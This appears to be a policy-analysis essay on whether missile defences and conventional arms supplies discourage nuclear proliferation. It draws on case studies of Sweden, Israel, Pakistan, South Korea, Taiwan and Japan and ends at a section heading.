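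American defences also do little to remove one important reason for acquiring nuclear weapons, which is to deter the United States from overthrowing the government. Powell argues that a government fighting for its survival will usually accept much more risk than an American government trying to overthrow it, so a small arsenal should deter the attempt unless American defences are nearly perfect. The former Indian army chief K. Sundarji summed up the lesson of the 1991 Gulf War as "don't mess with the United States without nuclear weapons".

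In Powell's main model, both sides have nuclear weapons, but his formula also suggests why a state with only defences is at a disadvantage. Defences raise the state's own resolve by reducing the damage it would suffer. But they do not lower its opponent's resolve, as a nuclear arsenal would by increasing the damage the opponent would suffer (its D). To resist blackmail with defences alone, a state would have to be so well protected that it could ignore the threat.

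Glaser and Fetter doubt that limited defences would make American leaders much less cautious, unless the leaders thought the defences almost perfect. American interests in most regional disputes are not vital, so a president would hesitate to risk even one city. The president would also know that nobody had tested the system against the actual enemy missiles or in fully realistic conditions, and that it could not stop a smuggled bomb. Leaders who overestimated the defences might follow a policy that was too risky.

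Yet Glaser and Fetter also think that moderately effective defences could be valuable if an attack came. When an enemy has only a few warheads, stopping one or two can save a large share of the people who would otherwise die. A defence can therefore have a fairly high d and still give leaders little confidence in a crisis. If allied leaders reason the same way, defences could greatly reduce their expected losses without making them feel able to resist nuclear threats.

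### Making small attacks useless

Brad Roberts is more optimistic about limited defences. He was the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy from 2009 to 2013 and helped to shape the policy he defends. His main example in *On the Strategic Value of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2014) is a war in which North Korea tries to win by frightening its opponents rather than defeating them.

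Roberts imagines the war as a series of decisions. North Korea might seize some territory, then fire conventional missiles at American bases in Japan. If that failed, it might set off a nuclear weapon offshore or high in the atmosphere, then threaten or carry out small nuclear strikes on Japan or on American military sites in Hawaii or Alaska. At each stage it would do limited damage and threaten more. The strategy requires North Korea to appear willing to go further, but also to stop if its opponents give way.

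Even limited defences make this kind of attack harder. Against a defence that lets through 4% of warheads, North Korea would need to fire 17 to have an even chance of landing at least one. An attack of that size would look much more like the start of an all-out nuclear war than a warning. Roberts thinks the threat of American retaliation should deter it.

Roberts argues that defences are useful even if an enemy can always build more missiles. North Korea would want to keep many of its missiles in reserve, and would probably fire them all only as a last resort. The defences need to stop small attacks early in a war, and they need to keep improving as the enemy's missiles do. He adds that defences give leaders time to think and reduce the pressure to strike first.

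The argument is persuasive for one, two or three nuclear missiles. But an attacker could use up the interceptors with conventional missiles and then fire one nuclear missile, getting past the defence without a large nuclear salvo.

Roberts and Powell agree that defences make the United States more willing to stand firm. Roberts expects this to discourage an enemy from escalating, while Powell expects it to make crises more dangerous unless the defences are extremely good. They disagree partly because Powell treats all nuclear attacks as alike, which he says is a simplification, while Roberts's argument depends on the difference between a small attack and a large one. Both could be right, because defences may make a small nuclear strike less tempting but also encourage the United States to press a dispute until events get out of control.

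Roberts also lists, among 16 benefits of missile defence, the opportunity for non-nuclear allies to help strengthen extended deterrence, which he says reduces their incentive to acquire nuclear weapons of their own. He gives no example of this happening. The benefit also comes from taking part in the defence, so it could exist even if d were low. Operating radars and interceptors gives an ally a role in its own protection that a promise alone does not.

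Roberts also thinks that defending the American homeland makes American promises more believable. Some allies once feared that a well-protected United States would instead stay out of their wars. Roberts replied in 2014 that every administration since the Cold War had chosen to remain engaged abroad. That was a reasonable answer at the time, but it will not reassure allies who now doubt that the United States will stay engaged.

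### What the rule leaves out

The decision rule counts only the losses from an attack, but nuclear weapons may have other benefits that defences do not affect. Suppose these benefits are worth 1 unit a year in the original example. Defences then have to prevent more than 60% of the loss, instead of 40%, before the state decides against the bomb. If the benefits are worth 2 units, the threshold is 80%. If they are worth more than 3, the state will build the bomb even if its defences are perfect.

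Resistance to coercion is one such benefit. A nuclear threat may make a state give up territory or abandon an ally without an attack taking place. Good defences would help the state refuse, but Powell's analysis suggests that moderate ones would not help much.

Glaser and Fetter note that intercontinental missiles are visible symbols of military power, and that a hostile government may want them mainly for prestige or to deter and coerce great powers.

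Domestic politics can change both the benefits and the drawbacks that a state weighs, because the leaders and scientists who gain from a nuclear programme may bear little of its burden. A rule that treats the state as a single careful decision-maker leaves this out.

Finally, a government does not know d. A government that cares only about average losses could use its best estimate, but one that fears disaster may plan for the worst. An average can also mislead because the enemy may know more about the defence's weaknesses than the defender does.

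Suppose a government thinks its defences are equally likely to prevent 80% or 20% of the loss. The average, 50%, is above the original threshold of 40%, so the government decides against the bomb. But suppose the enemy knows which figure is correct, and the yearly chance of attack is 1.6% if the defences are poor and 0.4% if they are good. The overall chance is still 1%, but most attacks come when the defences are poor. On average, the defences then prevent only 32% of the loss, so the bomb is once again worth building. A government in this position has a good reason for nuclear hedging, even if it accepts the interceptors.

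## Did supplying conventional and defensive weapons stop earlier nuclear programmes?

Long before they had missile defences to offer, governments hoped that well-armed allies would not want nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, Americans who wanted to limit both arms sales and proliferation faced a dilemma, because a frightened country that could not buy conventional weapons might build nuclear ones. In *Some reflections on the “dove's dilemma”*, Dunn (1981) thought that selling new defensive weapons, such as anti-tank missiles and scatterable mines, could help in some cases. But he expected them to be a poor substitute for a security guarantee and to do little about other motives for wanting the bomb.

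Harkavy (1981), in *Pariah states and nuclear proliferation*, argued that isolated states such as Taiwan and Israel considered nuclear weapons because they could not count on arms supplies or on a great power's help in a crisis. That suggests reliable supplies would reduce the temptation. MERIP (1983), a research group critical of American policy in the Middle East, thought arms sales there were making nuclear war more likely because a conventional war could get out of control, but this objection is mainly about the use of nuclear weapons rather than why states acquire them. Ferguson (2010) warns that arming one state can leave its neighbours outgunned and give them a reason to want nuclear weapons.

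Sweden, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all had nuclear programmes and obtained American conventional weapons. Israel and Pakistan built the bomb anyway. The other three stopped, but confidence in their conventional defences does not seem to have been the main reason for any of them.

### Sweden

Sweden, a neutral country with large conventional forces, gave up a serious nuclear programme in the 1960s, so it can look like the best example of conventional defence replacing the bomb. Its scientists had begun studying nuclear weapons within weeks of Hiroshima, and later planned an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invading army. According to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010), by the end of that period Sweden could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years.

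In the late 1950s the United States allowed Sweden to buy and manufacture American missile systems. It also cut the price of enriched uranium for power stations, on condition that buyers did not use it for weapons. By 1960 it firmly opposed a Swedish bomb. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, argues that dependence on American missile technology gave the United States leverage over Sweden. The cheaper uranium also drew Sweden away from heavy-water reactors, whose spent fuel was a better source of plutonium for weapons.

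For a decade, Sweden put off deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. In 1958 its parliament funded research into protection against nuclear attack, and scientists also used this research as cover for work on weapon design. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

The historian Wilhelm Agrell found that Swedish officers dropped the bomb before they concluded that conventional forces were sufficient. If strong conventional forces had made the bomb unnecessary, they should have reached that conclusion first. Agrell's study, which Gerner examines in detail in *The Swedish Defense Doctrine in the Postwar Era*, uses the secret papers of the staff who prepared the supreme commander's plan of 1962. The plan's threat analysis still implied that only nuclear weapons could defend Sweden effectively, but its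 recommendations assumed that conventional weapons would be enough. The officers later adopted the more modest aim of preparing for a limited attack, and no longer for one by a great power using all its strength.

Money explains the order better. While the staff were working on the plan, the air force's representative wanted them to "make clear which conventional arms could be acquired for the nuclear weapons money". The air force had supported the bomb in the early 1950s, but by 1961 it had other expensive projects to protect. Jonter reports that one was a new fighter, and that the army and navy feared the air force would get most of the nuclear money. In *Atomic Bombast*, Cole (1996) concludes that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional defences and a nuclear force together.

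Conventional weapons therefore competed with the bomb for money rather than serving the same purpose. A country that buys interceptors today may likewise have less to spend on a nuclear programme, but this effect disappears if a patron supplies them for free.

Gerner thinks Agrell gives too little weight to politics. In his view, senior officers probably knew by the late 1950s that they would not get the bomb, so the 1962 plan was an orderly retreat. Public support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965, while opposition rose from 36% to 69%. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's federation campaigned against the bomb. Tage Erlander, the prime minister, had once favoured nuclear weapons, but in 1961 he told his foreign minister that they would make Sweden more vulnerable.

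Some officers still wanted to keep the nuclear option open. The National Security Archive (2016), which publishes declassified American documents, describes how General Torsten Rapp kept asking for nuclear research money in the mid-1960s while Erlander delayed. Rapp had been sceptical as head of the air force in 1961, but was now supreme commander of all the services. Olof Palme, a future prime minister, had a different reason for keeping the option. In 1958 he argued that the threat of a Swedish bomb could push the great powers towards agreements on testing and proliferation. Conventional weapons could not have given Sweden that influence.

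Many Swedish officers also seem to have believed that the American nuclear umbrella covered their neutral country. Cole (1994), in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, calls this logic "most astonishing", but it had some basis. In 1960 the US National Security Council recorded that America would be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, states that Sweden secretly received American assurances in the 1960s. Jonter, however, found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government that it intended to help. He thinks officers inferred this from the growing military cooperation, and that the belief made the bomb easier to give up. If he is right, American missiles did help Sweden give up the bomb, but because officers took them as a sign that the United States would come to Sweden's aid.

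### Israel and the HAWK missile

In August 1962 President John F. Kennedy agreed to sell Israel the HAWK, a missile for shooting down low-flying aircraft. It was the first major American weapon system sold to Israel. American officials had estimated that six batteries and 300 missiles would cost about $37 million. The military case for the sale was reasonable. The Defense Department judged that Israel was increasingly vulnerable to air attack from the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then officially called (Jewish Virtual Library, *Pentagon Views on Acquisition by Israel of the Hawk Missile System*, 1962).

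Israel was also building a reactor at Dimona in the Negev desert, with French help, and Kennedy suspected that it was for weapons. Historians have therefore asked whether the HAWKs were supplied in exchange for nuclear restraint. The main document recommending the sale, Jewish Virtual Library's *Memorandum on Review of U.S. Policy Toward Israel* (1962), gives this idea little support and does not mention Dimona. In it, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, argues that the missiles would make Israel less likely to attack Egyptian airfields out of fear, but could also make an attack more likely, since a better-protected Israel would have less to lose. He wanted to try for a regional arms-limitation agreement before offering the missiles.

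Kennedy pursued access to Dimona separately. Cohen and Burr, in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, describe a visit by two American scientists on 26 September 1962, about a month after the HAWK decision. After months of American requests, their hosts offered them an apparently spontaneous tour on the way back from the Dead Sea. It lasted about 45 minutes, too short to see the whole installation, so if the HAWKs were meant to secure reliable access, they did not do so.

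Israel had asked for a security guarantee as well as the missiles. In December 1962 Kennedy privately assured Golda Meir, the foreign minister, that America would come to Israel's support if it were invaded, but there was no treaty. When David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, asked for a guarantee the following spring, Kennedy refused because such an open commitment would damage American relations with the Arab states.

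Kennedy turned to threats, warning Israel that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" if he could not get reliable information about Dimona (National Security Archive, 2019). Levi Eshkol, who had just succeeded Ben-Gurion, reluctantly agreed to visits. American scientists made six between 1964 and 1969, but Israel still achieved its nuclear weapons breakthrough. According to Haaretz, the American government lacked definitive evidence as late as 1965 that Israel was seeking nuclear weapons. That would have made any deal trading arms for nuclear restraint hard to enforce.

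A report by Robert Webber, the science attaché at the American embassy, suggests why better defences would not have been enough. In 1963 he seemed to accept the Israeli official view that the army could cope with any attack in the next few years. Yet he attributed the secrecy at Dimona partly to a firm decision to keep a weapons programme possible in case the region became more dangerous. He thought Israel was practising nuclear hedging, and being well defended for a few years does not remove the reason to hedge against later threats.

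The HAWK was only a limited test of the substitution argument, because it offered no protection against the combined Arab armies that Israel feared. The missiles could also help the nuclear programme by protecting the reactor at Dimona. In the 1967 war, an Israeli HAWK crew reportedly shot down one of Israel's own damaged aircraft as it flew towards Dimona.

### Pakistan and the F-16

Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after a war with India in which it lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh. India tested a nuclear device two years later. In 1979 the United States cut off most of its aid to Pakistan because of the country's secret uranium enrichment. But at the end of that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance.

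In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in economic and military aid over six years and agreed to sell it 40 F-16 fighters. James Buckley, the under secretary of state responsible for the negotiations, argued publicly that conventional arms would address the insecurity that made Pakistan want nuclear weapons.

Congress later wrote the same reasoning into law. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of it getting one. In 1984 Ronald Reagan had also asked Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5%, which is enough for power stations but far too low for a bomb.

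Pakistan took the aircraft and continued its programme. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush made the required certification every year until 1989, despite growing evidence against it. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush refused to certify. The United States stopped military aid and withheld 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

The policy clearly failed, perhaps because the F-16s were the wrong remedy. They did not remove India's advantage in conventional forces or counter its nuclear capability, and America had not promised to defend Pakistan against India. F-16s can also carry nuclear bombs, so the sale may have given Pakistan a better way to deliver one. India responded in part by ordering French Mirage 2000 fighters, which offset some of Pakistan's gain.

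The other explanation is that Washington never really enforced the bargain. As long as it needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan, Pakistani leaders had good reason to think they could keep both the arms and the nuclear programme. The case therefore shows that supplying arms under weakly enforced conditions failed to stop a determined state, but it provides less evidence about what a strict bargain could have achieved.

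### South Korea and Taiwan

The United States was much more willing to threaten South Korea and Taiwan, and both eventually stopped their nuclear programmes. South Korea began its programme after the United States announced in July 1970 that it would withdraw troops, and the 7th Infantry Division left the following year. As compensation, the Nixon administration promised about $1.5 billion over five years to modernise South Korea's forces. South Korea accepted the money and secretly began looking for a way to make plutonium.

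The United States also kept nuclear weapons in South Korea from 1958 to 1991, with nearly 950 there at the peak in the late 1960s. Together with a defence treaty and new conventional arms, these gave South Korea more protection than almost any other country without its own bomb. But President Park Chung Hee had just seen an American division leave, and he doubted that the rest of the protection would last.

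By 1975 South Korea was arranging to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. In June 1975 President Park Chung Hee said publicly that South Korea would develop nuclear weapons if it lost the protection of the American nuclear umbrella. The United States pressed South Korea and France to cancel the deal, and American officials warned Seoul that it was risking its security relationship with Washington and financing for its civilian reactors. The deal had collapsed by early 1976. President Jimmy Carter then revived South Korea's fear of abandonment by announcing that he would withdraw American ground troops, a plan he suspended in 1979.

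Accounts of when South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme range from 1975 to 1981. Park's intelligence chief killed him in October 1979, and General Chun Doo-hwan, who took power soon afterwards, badly needed American recognition. In 1981 Reagan welcomed Chun to Washington, promised to keep the troops in South Korea and agreed to sell it F-16s. The aircraft may have helped, but Chun probably wanted the recognition and the troops more. South Korean scientists kept some of their nuclear expertise. They separated a few milligrams of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium to as much as 77% in 2000, and the government reported neither experiment to international inspectors until 2004.

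Taiwan allows a clearer comparison between arms and a guarantee, because it lost its American defence guarantee but kept receiving American arms. It began seeking the means to make nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964. In 1976 and 1977 the United States forced it to stop work on separating plutonium. In 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing, and its defence treaty with Taiwan ended a year later. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 committed the United States to supplying defensive arms, but not to fighting for the island.

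Defensive arms did not end Taiwan's interest in the bomb. Its scientists continued secret work in the 1980s, until Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official and American informant, fled to the United States in January 1988 with evidence of the programme. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor and give up the related work. Taiwan complied because it depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel.

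In both cases, American arms seem to have been useful mainly because the United States could threaten to stop supplying them. Such a threat can be an effective way to prevent proliferation, but it is not what the substitution argument claims. A state that gives up a nuclear programme to keep its arms supplies may still believe that the bomb would protect it better. The threat also works only if the patron is willing to carry it out, which Pakistan had reason to doubt, and finds out about the programme.

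*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* argues instead that proliferation slows when the great powers cooperate to restrict the supply of nuclear technology. It counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons in the early Cold War, two in the late Cold War, and one between the end of the Cold War and 2014. France's withdrawal from the South Korean deal fits this account well. The totals alone are weak support for it, because the NPT and American pressure on allies also grew stronger over the same period. But if South Korea could not get a plutonium plant, its restraint is not evidence that it felt adequately defended.

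### What the statistics measure

Because case studies may give too much weight to unusual countries, political scientists have compared many states year by year to see which conditions tend to precede a nuclear programme.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, studied 154 countries between 1945 and 2000 and estimated how a country's circumstances changed its chance of exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons, treating each as a separate stage. States that faced serious external threats were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and states with a great power's security guarantee were less likely to. Poor countries were less able to build a bomb, and countries with open economies had less interest in one.

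Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled the decision to start a programme separately from the possession of weapons. Security concerns helped explain both, while technical ability was important for starting a programme. They also found that NPT members were less likely to start one. Their evidence that a nuclear-armed ally prevents proliferation was weaker than Singh and Way's.

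Bleek and Lorber (2014) combined a statistical analysis with a study of South Korea and concluded that security guarantees make allies less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, compared different kinds of commitment and found that nuclear weapons stationed on an ally's territory were associated with less proliferation. South Korea is an important exception, since it began its programme while hosting hundreds of American warheads.

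Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, asked whether stationed nuclear weapons deter attacks. They estimated each state's chance of facing a violent military challenge between 1950 and 2000, controlling for factors such as geography, type of government and other allies. States allied with a nuclear power faced fewer challenges, but stationing nuclear weapons on their territory did not seem to reduce the number further. If Reiter is also right, the weapons may reassure the ally without doing much to deter its enemies. Interceptors could in principle have the same effect.

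Research on burden-sharing, meaning how allies divide the work and cost of defence, suggests that supplying arms can have opposite effects depending on why a patron does it. An ally may see arms as evidence of commitment if troops come too, but as preparation for leaving if the arms replace troops, as they did in South Korea in 1971. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) argues that American troops in the region do much to make promises of protection believable, and that an alliance is better at preventing a nuclear programme than at ending one. *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (Blankenship, 2023) argues that pressing allies to do more for their own defence can also make them more independent.

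None of these statistical studies measures whether arms transfers or missile defences cause nuclear restraint, and there seems to be no published study that does. This may be partly because researchers tend to study conventional and nuclear weapons separately. The findings about guarantees don't answer the question, because a guarantee is a promise to fight for another state, while an arms sale may commit the seller only to supplying spare parts.

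### The selection problem

Even a study designed to test this would face a serious problem of selection bias, because patrons often arm the states that face the greatest threats, which are also the states most likely to want nuclear weapons. A simple comparison of states that received arms with states that did not could then make arms seem to encourage nuclear programmes even if they discourage them.

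Suppose 20 out of 100 states are strongly tempted by nuclear weapons, and the other 80 would never start a programme. Without foreign arms, each tempted state has a 50% chance of starting one. Arms cut this to 25%. A patron supplies 20 states, of which 16 are tempted. On average, the results are:

| | States that receive arms | States that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly tempted | 4 of 16 start a programme | 2 of 4 start a programme |
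| Not tempted | 0 of 4 | 0 of 76 |
| All states | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |

Arms have halved every tempted state's risk of starting a nuclear programme, but the states that receive them are eight times as likely to start one as those that do not. Only a comparison among tempted states shows that arms reduce the risk. Researchers cannot observe temptation directly, so they use substitutes such as a history of military disputes. These miss much of what matters, including a leader's private doubts about an ally.

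The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A patron may save its best weapons for states that have already given up their nuclear programmes, as the United States arguably did when it agreed to sell F-16s to South Korea's President Chun. It may also cut off a state that continues, as it did with Pakistan in 1990. A researcher who compared the two countries only in those years would find that the one without a bomb was receiving new arms, and could conclude that arms prevent proliferation, when nuclear decisions had determined who received them.

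Guarantees have the same problem. A nuclear state might avoid stationing warheads in a country it suspects of wanting a bomb, which would make the warheads look more effective than they are. Fuhrmann and Sechser looked for this pattern in another 2014 study and did not find it. That makes Reiter's result somewhat more believable, but nobody has done a similar check for interceptors.

All these estimates are fragile because only ten states had built nuclear weapons by 2014, so reclassifying one or two could change a result. Sweden, for example, is hard to classify. It had no alliance, so a dataset based on treaties would record it as giving up the bomb without protection, even though many of its officers believed the American nuclear umbrella covered their country.

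A better test would use a change in protection that was unrelated to how much the ally wanted the bomb. The withdrawal of American troops from South Korea in 1971 comes fairly close, because Richard Nixon was reducing commitments across Asia, not responding to a South Korean nuclear programme. South Korea received more arms and fewer American soldiers, and its interest in nuclear weapons rose. Because both changes came together, the case does not isolate the effect of the arms. They may have limited that rise, but they did not make up for the loss of the troops.

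## Is missile defence part of why Japan has no nuclear weapons?

Missile defence cannot explain why Japan first renounced nuclear weapons, because it did so about forty years before its first modern interceptors arrived. At most, missile defence helped Japan keep to that choice after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. Japan looks like the best example of the substitution argument because it has spent two decades building missile defences with the United States instead of building a bomb. China, Russia and North Korea all have nuclear missiles that can reach Japan, and it could build a bomb sooner than almost any other country without one.

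### How Japan gave up the bomb

Japan's postwar constitution renounces war, but the country's early postwar leaders did not think this ruled out nuclear weapons. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had the government's lawyers declare that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defence. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013) names four other conservative leaders who privately called for a Japanese bomb. Eisaku Sato, who became prime minister a few weeks after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, also favoured one at first.

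Sato backed away from the idea of a Japanese bomb when the United States firmly opposed it and offered to protect Japan. In 1965 he asked the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, for a pledge to use nuclear weapons against China if war broke out. McNamara and President Lyndon Johnson gave it. Some historians suspect that Sato had talked about a Japanese bomb mainly to get this pledge.

In December 1967 Sato announced three non-nuclear principles: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. The next year he presented the principles as one of four "pillars" of nuclear policy, alongside reliance on the American nuclear deterrent. Sato won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, although he had privately called the principles "nonsense".

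Meanwhile, the cabinet's research office had asked a group of academics whether Japan could and should build nuclear weapons. They reported in two parts, in 1968 and 1970. They thought that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily, but that a force able to deter China or the Soviet Union would be much harder to build and would isolate the country. They also thought Japan would probably lose more than it gained in any nuclear exchange, because its population is crowded into a few large cities. Samuels and Schoff find this last argument at the centre of every official study of a Japanese bomb. The academics' study cannot have inspired Sato's principles, because he announced them before the first part came out, but it gave later governments good reasons to keep them.

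Under the decision rule from earlier, such a country might forgo nuclear weapons even without any defences. Suppose again that it faces a 1% yearly chance of losing 1,000 units and that an arsenal costs 3 units a year. If the enemy doubts that such a vulnerable country would ever use the arsenal, having one might cut the chance of attack by only a fifth. The arsenal would then save an average of 2 units a year, which is less than it costs, so it would not be worth building.

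Japan did keep the option of building nuclear weapons later. A 1969 foreign ministry policy study recommended preserving the economic and technical potential to make them, whether or not Japan joined the NPT. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976, after the United States had given Japan more freedom to reprocess spent fuel. It also kept working towards a complete nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and separating plutonium.

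Takuya Kubo, a senior defence official, argued in 1971 that Japan had no choice but to rely on American extended deterrence. He thought that if Japan could develop nuclear weapons at any time, the United States would worry about proliferation and want to go on protecting it. This nuclear hedge was meant to influence Japan's ally more than its enemies. Interceptors cannot make such a hedge unnecessary, because a well-defended Japan would still want to keep American protection.

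### From the 1998 overflight to counterstrike capability

On 31 August 1998, North Korea fired a Taepodong-1 rocket over northern Japan. Before the end of the year, Japan agreed to do joint research on missile defence with the United States. The overflight probably settled a debate that was already well under way. *The logic of ballistic missile defence procurement in Japan (1994-2007)* (Shabalin, 2011) reports that the two governments had been discussing missile defence since 1993, and that by 1997 a large simulation by Japan's Defence Agency, using data supplied by the United States, had favoured a two-layer system.

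The joint research covered the sensor, warhead, second-stage rocket motor and a lighter nose cone for the SM-3 interceptor. In December 2003 the government decided to buy a complete system from the United States, with SM-3s on destroyers and Patriot PAC-3 batteries on land. The first PAC-3 battery entered service in March 2007, and that December the destroyer *Kongo* hit a test target near Hawaii.

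In 2006 Japan and the United States began developing a larger SM-3, the Block IIA, which flies faster and covers a wider area. Japan had to relax its ban on arms exports to take part, because it would be sending missile components to the United States. In an American test in November 2020, the Block IIA destroyed a target with the range of an intercontinental missile.

By then a more ambitious plan had collapsed. In 2017, when two more North Korean missiles flew over Japan, the cabinet approved Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of the destroyers' radar and interceptor system. Two sites, in Akita in the north and Yamaguchi in the west, would have covered the whole country and freed the destroyers for other work. But in June 2020 the defence minister, Taro Kono, stopped the project because his ministry could not guarantee that the interceptors' spent boosters would not hurt anyone when they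 fell. The ministry estimated that a redesign would take about 12 years and cost 200 billion yen. The government decided to put the equipment on two new ships instead.

The cancellation also revived the case for counterstrike capability, meaning conventional missiles that can hit launchers and bases on an attacker's territory. Shigeru Ishiba, then head of the Defence Agency, had called the idea worth considering in 2003. The agency asked for money to develop long-range missiles the following year, but Komeito, the junior party in the governing coalition, blocked the request.

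In December 2022 the government adopted counterstrike capability in a new National Security Strategy, arguing that it would be increasingly hard to deal with the threat through missile defence alone. It planned to buy 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles and to extend the range of Japanese ones. Until then Japan had relied on the United States to strike enemy territory, an arrangement defence planners described as Japan supplying the shield and the United States the sword. Since 2022 Japan has been acquiring conventional weapons that would let it carry out such strikes itself.

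### What Japan has now

Eight Japanese destroyers with the Aegis radar and combat system carry SM-3 interceptors, and the air force operates Patriot batteries around cities and bases. Two American radars on the coast of the Sea of Japan help track missiles. Two ships will replace Aegis Ashore, the first due in the 2027 fiscal year and the second a year later. Japan and the United States are also developing an interceptor for hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on their way to the target, but it won't be ready until the 2030s.

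Japan does not publish the number of its interceptors, but the leakage formula can be used to estimate how many it would need. Samuels and Schoff cite a 2013 estimate that North Korea had about 200 Nodong missiles, which can reach most of Japan. Firing two ship-based SM-3s at each would take 400 interceptors, almost as many as the United States is thought to have owned before the 2026 war. If each interceptor works four times out of five, roughly the SM-3's test record, eight missiles would get through on average. If ten of the 200 carried nuclear warheads, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of them got past the ships. Patriots might stop it, but only if it was heading for a place they protect. Japan would need more interceptors against China, which has many more missiles than North Korea.

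A defence like this could defeat a small attack and save many lives in a larger one, but it is far from enough to let Japan ignore a nuclear threat.

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of both 2024 and 2025. The amount held in Japan rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes, and the rest was abroad. The 2024 figures are from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025). The 2025 figures are from a Chinese arms-control official's account of the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), reported in 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*. The official had an interest in making the stock sound alarming, but the figures are consistent with those for 2024.

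Japan's domestic plutonium stock grew by 1.3 tonnes during 2025, while its overseas stock, held in Britain and France, fell by the same amount. Japan separated no more plutonium that year, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) reports that 32 assemblies of plutonium fuel left France for a Japanese power station in November 2025, and these probably account for at least part of the domestic increase. The commission expects the long-delayed reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to be finished in the 2026 fiscal year, but the plant will not separate any plutonium that year.

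International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. By that measure, the plutonium in Japan would be enough for more than 1,200. It comes from power reactors, which makes it less suitable for weapons, and some of it has already been made into fuel, so Japan would have to extract it again. Private companies own much of the rest. But Samuels and Schoff calculated in 2013 that even the two tonnes the government itself then held in Japan would be enough for several hundred weapons.

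Japan would need more than fissile material to build a nuclear force. It has no experience of designing warheads and nowhere to test them. A force hidden at sea would be the hardest to destroy, but it would require submarines that can launch ballistic missiles. Estimates of how long Japan would take range from six months to more than ten years, largely because some refer to a single bomb and others to an arsenal that could survive an attack.

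### Did the defences help Japan to abstain after 2006?

The best evidence that missile defence reduced Japan's incentive to acquire nuclear weapons comes from a 1995 Defence Agency study. The study found little value in a Japanese bomb but left open whether a nuclear-armed North Korea could give Japan reason to consider one. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006 and five more by 2017. Japan still did not build a bomb, and missile defence was the most important military measure it had taken in the meantime.

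Missile defence may have helped keep Japan non-nuclear by giving its governments a way to respond to threats. After a nuclear test or a missile flight over Japan, a prime minister could order more interceptors, move Patriot batteries into Tokyo and send destroyers to sea. Without these options, politicians who wanted a nuclear programme might have won more support. This is plausible but hard to prove, because it depends on what Japan would have done without interceptors.

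The timing of events in 2006 doesn't fit well with the idea that missile defence helped keep Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons. When North Korea carried out its first nuclear test, Japan had ordered interceptors but none were ready for use. Taro Aso, the foreign minister, said Japan was able to build nuclear weapons. Nine days after the test, the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, promised in Tokyo that the United States would use the full range of its power to defend Japan. The crisis over Japan's nuclear intentions passed before Japan had any SM-3 interceptors at sea.

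The same year, the government asked for a secret study of how long it would take to build a small nuclear warhead, even though it was already committed to missile defence. The newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported in December the study's finding that Japan would need at least three to five years to make a trial version.

Ishiba's career illustrates the same combination. He headed the Defence Agency when Japan decided to buy missile defences in 2003. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, when many Japanese people wanted to close the country's nuclear power stations, he argued for keeping them because they would allow Japan to produce a warhead quickly. Satoshi Morimoto, defence minister in 2012, also called nuclear power a latent deterrent. Both men treated interceptors and nuclear latency as separate precautions, and saw no reason to give up one because Japan had the other.

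Japan's plutonium stock also did not shrink as its missile defences grew. It was 44.3 tonnes at the end of 2011 and is 44.4 tonnes now. But the stock would probably have stayed high even if the government had lost all interest in a bomb, because Japan had planned to burn the plutonium in power stations, and most of these stood idle after Fukushima.

Opinion polls do not show a turning point either, as support for the three non-nuclear principles was about as strong before the interceptors came as after. More than 75% of Japanese people supported the principles when the Cold War was ending, polls in 2006 and 2013 gave much the same result, and the figure in April 2026 was 75%. The share who thought the American nuclear umbrella necessary rose from about 20% in 1995 to almost half in 2010. If people had seen missile defence as a replacement for American nuclear weapons, that share should have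 fallen, unless the growing threat from North Korea and China outweighed the effect.

### The umbrella, the vetoes and the public

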